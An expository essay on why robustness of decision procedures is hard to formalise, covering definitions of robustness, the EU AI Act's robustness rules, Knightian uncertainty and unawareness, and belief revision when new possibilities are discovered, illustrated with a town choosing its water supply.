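# Why robustness is hard to formalise: performing well in unpredicted and unpredictable situations

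## What is being claimed when a decision procedure is called robust?

Robustness is the capacity of a system to keep working when circumstances change. Engineers want it in bridges and autopilots, biologists study it in cells, and economists and computer scientists look for it in decision rules. The word's meaning varies somewhat across these fields. Lesne (2008) compared its uses in physics, engineering and biology, and argued that the meaning depends crucially on the kind of disturbance the system has to withstand.

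A decision procedure, such as a hospital's triage protocol or the software that steers a car, is a rule that turns available information into an action. A rule that acts repeatedly is usually called a policy. Calling such a rule robust is a claim about how it would perform in circumstances other than the present ones. A mathematical version of the claim needs some description of those circumstances, but the most damaging ones are often those nobody thought to describe.

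Suppose a town must choose its water supply. It can build a reservoir, which is cheap and works very well as long as it rains. It can build a desalination plant, which makes fresh water from the sea and costs more but hardly depends on rainfall. Or it can build a smaller version of each. The payoffs below are invented and already account for cost, and higher payoffs are better.

| Plan | Normal year | Dry year | Severe drought |
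|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Desalination | 60 | 58 | 55 |
| Mixed | 78 | 66 | 40 |

Each column is a situation (decision theorists say "state"), meaning one complete way the circumstances relevant to the decision could turn out. The three columns make up the situation set, which is the set of situations that a claim of robustness covers. The table has no column for a chemical spill in the reservoir or a tenfold rise in the price of electricity. Decision theorists have rules for choosing from such a table without probabilities, but these rules consider only the situations in the table. Two examples are maximin, which compares the plans' worst results, and minimax regret, which compares their largest shortfalls from the best available plan.

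### The parts of the claim

Is the reservoir robust? As it stands, the question has no answer. In everyday speech a person with a strong immune system is robust, and so is a reliable coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of machine learning, trace the trouble to this usage, because it leaves the range of situations open. Their replacement has four parts. The target is the thing that must stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the collection of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D_M for the domain and α for the tolerance. Then T is robust to M when

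$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D_M$$

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M) = m comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to m, rather than just observing that value. Robustness doesn't require anyone to carry out the intervention, only that the target would remain stable if they did.

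In general, a robustness claim specifies a procedure, a measure of its performance, a set of changes, and an acceptable loss. The target covers the procedure and the measure, while the modifier and the domain fix the changes. Suppose the town accepts a loss of up to 25 points from the normal year. The reservoir is then robust to a dry year, when it loses 20. If the domain also includes severe drought, the reservoir is not robust at the same tolerance, because it loses 80.

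Freiesleben and Grote do not regard the limited domain as a defect. They point out that if a target stays stable under every possible intervention on the modifier, then the modifier is not a cause of the target and the robustness is trivial, as when a coffee machine is robust to changes in the price of tea. Robustness claims worth making therefore have a restricted domain, which someone has to choose.

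Choosing which changes to test for takes knowledge of the world that the formula does not contain. One of their cases is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-ray images. An auditor can run it on images from several makes of scanner, and steady performance is a reason to trust it in a clinic, but not evidence of how it would handle a change in the disease. In another version of the case, the model works from symptoms. A dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID in 2020 but were much less common with the variants of late 2022. An auditor in 2020 could have applied the definition correctly and still left out that change.

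The definition also tests whether a plan's payoff is stable, not whether it is high. Desalination's payoff never moves more than 5 points from its normal-year value, so it passes at a tolerance where both other plans fail. Yet in a dry year the reservoir still yields 80 after losing 20 points, while desalination yields 58. If d is an ordinary distance, a plan whose payoff rose sharply in a dry year would also fail, because a distance ignores direction. Anyone who cares only about losses has to specify that in the definition.

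Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, illustrate a similar tension with an imaginary foraging animal. One number from 0 to 10 describes its environment, such as how fast prey arrive, and another describes its policy, such as how strongly it prefers exploiting known food to exploring for more. A policy of about 4 performs best when the environment is at 2, but its performance collapses when the environment rises to 3. A policy of 9 is steadier but does rather poorly where prey are scarce. They write that the question of which is better overall is "formally unanswerable in any absolute sense". The answer depends on which environments the animal will meet and how often, and on whether a single collapse kills it or only lowers its average performance.

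### Scoring robustness by degrees

A pass-or-fail test discards a good deal of information, and in 2007 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a score in its place. Noman, Monjo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks*, set out his formula for the robustness R of a system s in performing a function a:

$$R^{s}_{a,P} = \int_{P} \psi(p)\, D^{s}_{a}(p)\, dp$$

P is the space of perturbations, Kitano's word for disturbances from inside or outside the system. The weight ψ(p) is the probability of perturbation p. D(p) measures how much of the system's function remains under p. It is zero if the system fails under p, and otherwise f(p)/f(0), performance under the perturbation divided by performance without it.

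In the reservoir example, the normal year is the undisturbed case, and P contains the dry year and the severe drought. The surviving fractions are 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the score is 0.5. If dry years are nine times as likely as severe droughts, it is 0.74. If the town also counts a payoff of 20 as failure, the last term becomes zero and the score falls to 0.72. A rare disaster therefore barely lowers Kitano's score, whereas under Freiesleben and Grote's condition a single intolerable case in the domain defeats the claim of robustness. But the user has to choose P, ψ and the threshold for failure.

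To apply the formula, Noman and colleagues had to choose which disturbances to count and how likely each one was. They used simulated evolution to search for small networks of genes whose activity oscillates, as it does in a body clock. Testing a network against every possible disturbance would have taken too much computation, so they drew 10,000 random settings of its biochemical parameters, treated them all as equally likely, and counted the share under which the network still oscillated. The three-gene networks they found averaged 4.19%, 80.01% and 94.68% at low, medium and high cooperativity, which is roughly how sharply a gene responds to the molecules that regulate it. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they are shares of the sampled settings, not of everything that could happen to a cell. They may well change if the settings are drawn from wider ranges or the extreme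 ones are given more weight.

### The ordinary idea

People who call an agent robust are often thinking of exactly the cases that P leaves out. *Being a Robust Agent* (Raemon, 2018), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes robustness as "being able to succeed at novel challenges in complex domains". The forum's wiki entry, by Raemon and Ruby, describes robust agents as decision-makers who perform well in a variety of situations and can adapt to new circumstances. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by making choices, though most of the advice is for people. Raemon allows that instinct and folk wisdom are enough when goals are simple and the rules are clear, but they tend to fail when the environment is about to change, when a plan runs into many edge cases, or when people must cooperate without a reliable mechanism for it.

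Raemon describes a robust agent by its traits: goals and decision procedures it has chosen deliberately, a detailed understanding of its own workings, consistent preferences, and strategies that hold up among confused allies and active adversaries. Unlike the formulas, this description doesn't require anyone to specify what the novel challenges will be, but it also provides no test of robustness. Whether people with these traits do better when surprised is an empirical question. Raemon supports the claim that they do with argument and personal experience, and concedes that rebuilding one's decision-making from the ground up can leave a person worse off in the short term.

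Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) come closer to a definition in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They want an agent to "succeed or at least fail gracefully in the face of novel unforeseeable situations". This supplies three parts of the four-part form: a procedure, a rough measure of performance and, in graceful failure, a tolerated loss. Structural engineers have made graceful failure somewhat more specific. The European design code EN 1990, which Gluck and colleagues quote, requires that damage from events such as an explosion, an impact or a human error not be out of proportion to the original cause. The fourth part, the set of changes, is the difficult one, because its members are described only as situations nobody could have foreseen. A tester cannot build such a situation to try the agent in, since building it requires foreseeing it.

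### "Unexpected situations" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the ordinary idea of robustness into law. It places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, for example in health care, education and law enforcement. Under *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these systems should be resilient to "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations". The binding text in *Article 15* requires them to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but omits unexpected situations. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks.

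The recital gives an example of a remedy, a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This is a sensible way to fail gracefully, but someone must still draw the boundaries in advance, and an unexpected situation that falls inside them will not trigger the mechanism.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, complain that the Act's robustness provisions contain no parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability, and leave such detail to technical standards. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then, a report on neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. By Freiesleben and Grote's reasoning, no interesting system could meet that definition. Tamponi and colleagues want providers to answer two questions, "robustness of what"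 and "robustness to what". They show how much the answers can differ between similar systems by comparing two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One group of researchers tested a kidney cancer network against six kinds of deliberate image manipulation. Another group trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the drop in the same statistic, but a hospital could learn little from either result about the other kind of threat.

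Providers were to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems under the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I.

### Kinds of ignorance

The word "unexpected" covers conditions that call for different treatment. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure. A town with a long rainfall record and a steady climate faces risk, because it can estimate how often dry years come. Knightian uncertainty is the case where there are no well-grounded probabilities. If the climate is shifting and the record contains no severe drought, the town may know that one could happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is. Unawareness goes further, and means not having conceived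 of a possibility at all.

Lehman and colleagues put Knightian uncertainty and "unknown unknowns" in the same cell of their table of knowns and unknowns. The difference matters in practice because a town with no probability for severe drought can still fill in the drought column and compare 20, 55 and 40, while a town that has never thought of a chemical spill has no column for it.

Some economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as an example, thought it invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". On this view, the town has a probability for severe drought even if it has never written one down, and an economist could in principle infer it from the bets the town would accept. Friedman's argument is a serious objection to Knightian uncertainty, but it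 doesn't apply to unawareness, because an event nobody has conceived of is not among those to which people assign probabilities.

Unawareness is not always someone's fault. An unpredicted situation is one that somebody could have foreseen but nobody did, while an unpredictable situation is one that nobody could have foreseen when the decision was made. If algae clog the intake of the desalination plant, the planners failed to predict something that a marine biologist could have told them about, so more research would have helped. More research would not have helped a town engineer in 1900 foresee contamination by synthetic compounds that no chemist had yet made.

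Whether a situation is unpredictable or merely unpredicted depends on who is trying to predict it. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained only in the United States and then sent to Britain. Driving on the left is new to the trained system but common knowledge to its designers, so for them the situation is at most unpredicted. Gluck and colleagues make a related point about their forager. Suppose its environment, which has always stayed between 0 and 10, suddenly takes the value 20. Human engineers can use a theory of how the world works to extend the performance curve beyond recorded values. This lets them prepare for environments they can imagine but have never experienced, while natural selection can respond only to environments that have already occurred.

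Lawyers mark the boundary with the word "reasonably". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and adopt measures against them. It must evaluate any other risks from data it gathers once the system is on the market, so it learns of a risk that nobody could have foreseen only after the first users have encountered it.

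## Why can the possible situations not be listed in advance?

Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of situations. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework a plan f assigns a result f(s) to every situation s. If a person's preferences among plans obey certain consistency axioms, she chooses as though she had a probability p(s) for each situation and a utility u for each result, and picked the plan with the highest value of

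$$\sum_{s} p(s)\, u(f(s))$$

The sum runs over the situation set, so a situation missing from the set contributes nothing to it, however bad that situation would be.

### Small worlds

Savage did not think people could run their lives by this rule. He wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way, a remark his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He meant the theory for what he called small worlds. Binmore writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage considered it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else.

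Savage explained the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs, which Binmore also discusses in *Making decisions in large worlds*. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but a large world has some bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an industrial example of each. A manufacturer who wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use solid geometry to find the best can, and can safely claim that no other design uses less. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot safely claim to have found the best design, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

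Savage's picnic and his chess game are hard for different reasons. The rules of chess determine every legal position, so a complete list exists in principle but is too long to use, and a faster computer would help. No rules determine what can happen at a picnic, so the planner has to think of the possibilities.

The item missing from the list can be an idea. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King write, in a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." This is a little too strong. Someone who had never seen a wheel could still have bet that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, but she could not have worked out the consequences, such as the need for roads.

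An epidemic is a milder case. In his essay *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay points out that he and Mervyn King had told readers of their 2020 book of the same title to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. He denies that the coronavirus pandemic was unimaginable in the way the wheel was before its invention, but he also thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 had been. A planner can add a "new virus" column to a table before the virus exists, but filling it in is harder because the payoffs depend on how the virus spreads and whom it kills.

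### A proof that one list leaves no room for unawareness

Economists often use a single list of situations to describe both the world and what a person knows about it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that such a model cannot represent a person who has failed to think of something. They borrowed an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Hart did not know that the regulations would block his driveway, and it would be absurd to say that he knew he didn't know.

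Let Ω be the situation set, and let an event be any subset of it. Write K(E) for the set of situations in which the person knows that E has occurred, U(E) for those in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬E for all the situations outside E. The theorem places three conditions on unawareness:

- Plausibility: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$. Someone unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that they don't know.
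- KU introspection: $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$. Nobody knows that they are unaware of that particular event, although they may well suspect that they have missed something.
- AU introspection: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A further condition, necessitation, concerns knowledge. It states that $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, so the person always knows that one of the situations in Ω is the actual one. The proof then takes one line:

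$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset$$

Suppose there is a situation in which Hart is unaware of the rule against his driveway, and call the rule E. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of U(E), his own unawareness. Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that he does not know that he doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection he never knows U(E), so the event "Hart does not know U(E)" contains every situation and is Ω itself. Hart therefore does not know Ω. By necessitation, he always knows Ω, so the supposed situation cannot exist. The same argument applies to any other event, so Hart is never unaware of anything.

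The proof depends on a modelling shortcut: a standard model identifies a statement with the set of situations in which it is true, so all statements that are true in every situation count as the same event. A convoluted fact about Hart's ignorance of his own ignorance is then the same event as "it will rain or it won't", so he cannot miss one without missing the other.

Dropping necessitation doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if knowing an event implies knowing whatever follows from it, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. They also show that a person unaware of one thing is unaware of everything, under the mild assumption that anyone aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either holds or doesn't.

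In their view, the problem arises because the model uses each situation as both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the person's own. If Hart has never thought of the regulations, his descriptions should leave them out. Likewise, a robustness analysis with a single set of situations cannot represent the designer's failure to think of a column.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the derivation but dispute what it shows. The proof needs the three conditions to hold in every situation in the model, and they see no reason to require this of situations that the analyst adds only to represent what the person considers possible. They construct a model with three situations. In the one that represents the real case, all three conditions hold and the person is unaware of an event. In one of the others, the person knows what they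 are unaware of, but that situation is not meant to describe any real person.

They then give a short proof of their own that needs only the real situation. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. If a person is aware of some event E, they are also aware of Ω, because E is the same set as "E and Ω". Ω is "not ∅", so the person is aware of the empty event ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F", so the person is aware of every event.

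Fritz and Lederman escape this result by questioning the assumption about "and". They separate three meanings of awareness: paying attention to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had the concepts to notice that the dog did nothing in the night-time, but he wasn't attending to it. They conclude that a single list may be inadequate for one of the three meanings but can serve for the other two. The assumption about "and" seems hardest to deny when awareness means having the concepts, since a planner who can conceive of a chemical spill during a drought can surely conceive of a chemical spill. The wheel example is also about missing concepts. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, tries to keep the single list by revising a different assumption, necessitation.

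### Several lists instead of one

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of situations with several, some richer than others. Schipper's survey *Unawareness* (2014) illustrates the idea with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would cut the value by $20, and the buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility.

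The model has four situation sets. The richest contains four situations, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. A poorer set contains only "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", another only "innovation" and "no innovation", and the poorest has a single situation that specifies neither. Deleting the details that a poorer set cannot express turns each rich situation into its counterpart in that set. Whatever the true situation is, the owner considers only the two situations in the lawsuit set possible. He is therefore uncertain about the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation. He also knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, so he thinks the buyer's set is the poorest one.

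This blocks the 1998 proof at the step that treated "Hart never knows U(E)" as the whole of Ω. In the lawsuit set, a statement about the innovation is neither true nor false, because that set cannot express it. Even a statement about the innovation that is never false is therefore true only in the sets rich enough to express it, and the owner can fail to know it while knowing everything that is trivially true in his own terms.

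Someone still has to write down the whole structure, which Schipper describes as the analyst's model, with the owner's and the buyer's models as parts of it. The analyst in the example knows about both the lawsuit and the innovation, and lists nine situations instead of the standard model's four. With n yes-or-no possibilities, the standard model needs 2ⁿ situations and the layered model needs 3ⁿ, so for ten possibilities they need 1,024 and 59,049. The layered model is useful when one party knows more than another, as when an auditor reviews a town's plans, but it cannot represent a possibility that nobody, including the analyst, has thought of.

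### An agent smaller than its world

Even a planner who had every concept she needed could not list all the possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the town's future yield more than a million situations, and three hundred yield about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Demski and Garrabrant make a more general argument in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy, in contrast, is playing real life. She is part of the world she is trying to influence, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that conflict with its observations.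 Emmy cannot store even one hypothesis that is both complete and correct, so the truth is not among the models she considers. This violates the assumption known as realizability. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, avoids the problem only because no computer could run it.

The argument rules out describing the possible situations in complete detail, but a planner can describe a set of situations without listing its members. "Annual rainfall between 0 and 1,000 millimetres" covers infinitely many situations in a few words. The laws of physics may also turn out to be short. If so, Emmy could write them down, and her only limitation would be that she couldn't work out what they imply, including about her own next action.

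However, short descriptions can omit details that matter. The column for a dry year covers years with a dry spring and years with a dry autumn. If the reservoir fills mainly in spring, these should have different payoffs, and the figure of 80 may be wrong for both. A coarse column is safe only when the details it omits make little difference to the result, and being sure of that requires knowing a good deal about those details. Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems includes how to keep several models of the same world at different levels of detail, and how to move between them.

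### People who learn

A list that is complete when the planner writes it may be incomplete a year later, because people discover things and act on them. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this Shackle-Popper indeterminism, after the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, who developed the idea separately. What people know influences how they behave, and tomorrow's discoveries are by definition unknown today, so tomorrow's behaviour is not entirely predictable. Ben-Haim also holds that some laws of behaviour do not exist until the discoveries that shape them have been made.

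The planner's own choice can create a situation that was not listed. Suppose the town builds the desalination plant, and local farmers use the reliable supply to grow a profitable crop that needs a lot of water. Demand for water doubles. None of the payoffs in the table included this increase, and it would not have happened if the town had chosen the reservoir. Lehman and colleagues describe the same process in evolution, where each organism is part of other organisms' environment. For example, when trees grow tall, their high branches create a new situation for giraffes.

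Ben-Haim's cautious conclusion is hard to dispute but fairly weak. The argument holds only for discoveries that are new to everyone, since a teacher can often predict what a pupil will discover tomorrow. Behaviour that is not entirely predictable may still be largely predictable. A water company, for example, can forecast demand within a range without knowing every invention that will affect it. The forecast fails when a discovery pushes demand outside the range, and Ben-Haim thinks such structural changes dominate economic and social history.

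Ben-Haim also uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" to illustrate an older difficulty about learning from the past. Something is grue if it is green until a certain time and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". A century of rainfall records fits both a stable climate and one that is stable only until next year. Background knowledge helps in choosing between them, but Ben-Haim notes that one can always construct grue-like hypotheses that fit that knowledge too. The same doubt applies to the prediction that stones will keep falling, so it gives a planner little help in deciding which lists to distrust.

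### A theorem about robustness claims

If no list is complete, someone might hope to state a robustness claim without one. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, presents a theorem against this, as part of an argument that "artificial general intelligence" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Let μ be a probability distribution over tasks τ, and let Π(τ) be the agent's performance on a task. Let 𝒟 be a family of perturbations, each of which turns a task τ into an altered task Δ(τ). The agent is robust if, for every Δ in 𝒟,

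$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\Delta(\tau)) \ge \Pi(\tau) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The condition is that each perturbation in the family lowers the agent's performance by more than ε on at most a share δ of tasks. According to the theorem, this condition fails whenever some perturbation in the family lowers performance by more than ε on a set of tasks with positive probability.

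The theorem is false as printed. Let h be the share of tasks that the perturbation harms by more than ε. The proof bounds the probability on the left by 1 − h, which is less than 1, and then claims that 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero. If h is 1% and the tolerance δ is 5%, the probability is 99%, which exceeds the required 95%. The condition fails exactly when h is greater than δ, which only restates the definition.

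Majumdar's corollary is that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, their distribution, the perturbations, the performance measure and the agent's resources. This holds despite the error because it doesn't depend on the theorem. Nobody can evaluate the formula without specifying the distribution μ and the family 𝒟. Freiesleben and Grote's definition already required this kind of specification. Neither the corollary nor the definition shows that the stated set of changes must always leave something out.

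A companion result about shifts in the distribution needs a similar correction. Majumdar mixes a little extra probability of a task the agent fails into the original distribution, and concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy a guarantee of general competence. But his proof works only when the added probability exceeds the tolerated failure rate. If an agent fails 2% of tasks and is allowed to fail 5%, the new task breaks the guarantee only if it makes up more than about 3.1% of the new mixture. Worst-case guarantees are more fragile because, as he notes, adding one sufficiently bad task to the family changes the worst case, however rare that task is.

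### Can people be treated as if they had a complete list?

Milton Friedman objected that we may treat people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event. If so, much of this would be harmless. The main support for his view is an argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Kay summarises. Anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities is open to a "Dutch book", a series of attractive bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a drought, and $60 for another worth $100 if there isn't, will spend $120 to win $100. The economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell concluded that denying that people have such probabilities means denying that they can choose consistently among lotteries.

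Kay accepts that consequence. He replies that rational people do not bet on most things. They say "I don't know" and decline, partly because a stranger who offers odds on an unusual event probably knows something they don't. This is good advice for bets with strangers, but the town cannot decline to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice about its water supply.

Friedman's defenders can therefore learn a little from what the town builds. Suppose that only a normal year and a severe drought are possible, and that the payoffs measure what the town cares about. If p is the probability of severe drought, the reservoir has an expected payoff of 100 − 80p, the mixed plan 78 − 38p and desalination 60 − 5p. The reservoir is best when p is below about 0.52, so building it shows only that the town acts as if p were in that range.

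Friedman's argument has more difficulty with the chemical spill. Two towns could both build the reservoir, even though one council judged a spill extremely unlikely and the other never thought of it. An economist can accurately describe both choices as if each council had assigned a spill a tiny probability. But if a visiting chemist then asks each council whether it has considered a spill, the first has no reason to change its plan, while the second may well change it. The question contains no evidence about how often spills happen, and Savage's axioms do not tell the second council how to revise its probabilities.

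## Can probability be given to possibilities nobody has thought of?

Under the 1998 conditions on unawareness, the council that never thought of a chemical spill could still have suspected that its table had gaps. It could then have added a column headed "something else", reserved some probability for it, and gone on using Savage's rule. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all hypothesis. Abner Shimony recommended it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. Without it, a new theory starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities using evidence, can never raise it.

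The trouble comes when evidence arrives. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. In a clean kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that result is 1 in 10 billion for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. Suppose the inspector had reserved 1% for "something else" and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Her new probability for the catch-all C, given the evidence E, is

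$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{\tau x}{\tau x + \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}$$

Here τ is the 1% she reserved, x is the probability of five positives if something else is true, and the sum covers the two kinds of kitchen. The catch-all's final probability depends heavily on x. It is 98% if x is 1, 66% if x is 1/32, as it would be if each test were a coin toss, and below 0.1% if x is one in 100,000. The inspector has no good way to choose among these values, because "something else" implies no particular value of x. It includes both contaminated test strips that turn every result positive and faulty strips that never turn positive.

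de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. Someone who gets a wrapped book from a friend devoted to experimental literature can sensibly bet that it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if she cannot name a third genre. A physicist who knows how many past theories ended up on the scrapheap can be confident that today's will too. These examples show that τ need not be arbitrary, and background knowledge may sometimes constrain x as well. They are less help to the inspector, who has no record of earlier inspections that went wrong in ways she had not foreseen.

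A more basic doubt is that the catch-all may not mean anything definite to the person using it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), argue that "everything not on my list" makes sense only relative to some larger set that the planner has no access to. They admit that this argument may rule out too much, since people have opinions about many propositions whose content they cannot spell out.

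### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn solve this by leaving τ and x blank. The inspector can no longer calculate how probable a careless kitchen is, but she can still compare its probability with that of a clean one, because the unknown terms cancel when she divides one by the other. If the two started out equally probable, a careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one.

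But both explanations make five positives very unlikely, which prompts her to consider contaminated strips. She separates this new hypothesis from the catch-all and decides, after the fact, what probability it should have had at the start. If she gives all three hypotheses the same starting probability, contamination comes out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Among the hypotheses on her list, the probability of a careless kitchen has fallen from almost 100% to about 0.03%, even though she has tested no more dishes. She did not get the new hypothesis from the formulas, and Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce one as external to their model.

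They also accept that their inspector has only conditional beliefs. She knows what to think if the truth is on her current list, but she assigns no probability to its being there. This may be a good way to report a scientific finding, but a town that has to build something needs to know how far to rely on the list, which depends on the missing probability.

The approach also loses the guarantee that a standard Bayesian's predictions will, under fairly general conditions, eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on her list from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version lacks this guarantee because the learner can be misled indefinitely by new false hypotheses, each tailored to the data already seen. The proposed repair restores a form of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old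 data, but the inspector suspected the strips only because that hypothesis fit the old data.

### Keeping the old ratios

When somebody thinks of a new possibility and gives it a probability, the old probabilities have to fall so that the total stays at 1. Suppose a waterworks expects its next interruption to come from a pump failure, with probability 0.6, or a burst main, with probability 0.4. An engineer then points out that contamination could also interrupt the supply. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. If contamination gets 0.1, pump failure drops to 0.54 and a burst main to 0.36, which keeps the ratio at three to two. In general, if the new possibility gets probability q, each old probability p becomes (1 − q)p.

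They called the rule reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility is added, the rule scales down the probabilities of the existing ones, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. If the waterworks later rules out contamination, the other two probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule does not determine the probability of the new possibility. In the example, the 0.1 is simply a judgment about contamination. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule leaves the revised probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow them down.

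### Discoveries that bear on the old possibilities

Keeping the ratios seems right for the waterworks because contamination has no obvious bearing on whether pumps or mains are the weaker point. But many discoveries do affect the relative probabilities of old possibilities. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship.

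The ratios can also change when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language matters too. You think the cinema's owner would choose a film with simple language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

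Defenders of the rule can split such cases into two steps. In the first, you become aware of the party and keep the old ratios. In the second, you learn something that changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a rule of this kind, because by the time anyone can measure a person's new beliefs, she may already have taken in other information. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because nothing happens between the two steps that you could have learned from. Also, if the second step can be any revision, the rule no longer restricts where a person's beliefs end up.

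Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two cases that are harder to handle this way. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. In the second, you think a fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives natural revisions of your probabilities, using an invented figure of 0.2 for the new possibility.

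| Case | First old possibility | Second old possibility | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord 0.5 | Bob 0.5 | not considered |
| Singer, after | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin, before | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.5 | not considered |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 |

The two cases have the same structure and numbers before the discovery. Afterwards, the probabilities for the landlord and Bob should keep their ratio, but those for heads and the lion should not, because a new engraving doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. Applying the rule to every old proposition at once also creates a worse problem. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both started at 0.5, so they would have to stay equal, which means the other tenant would have zero probability of being the singer. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on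 the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

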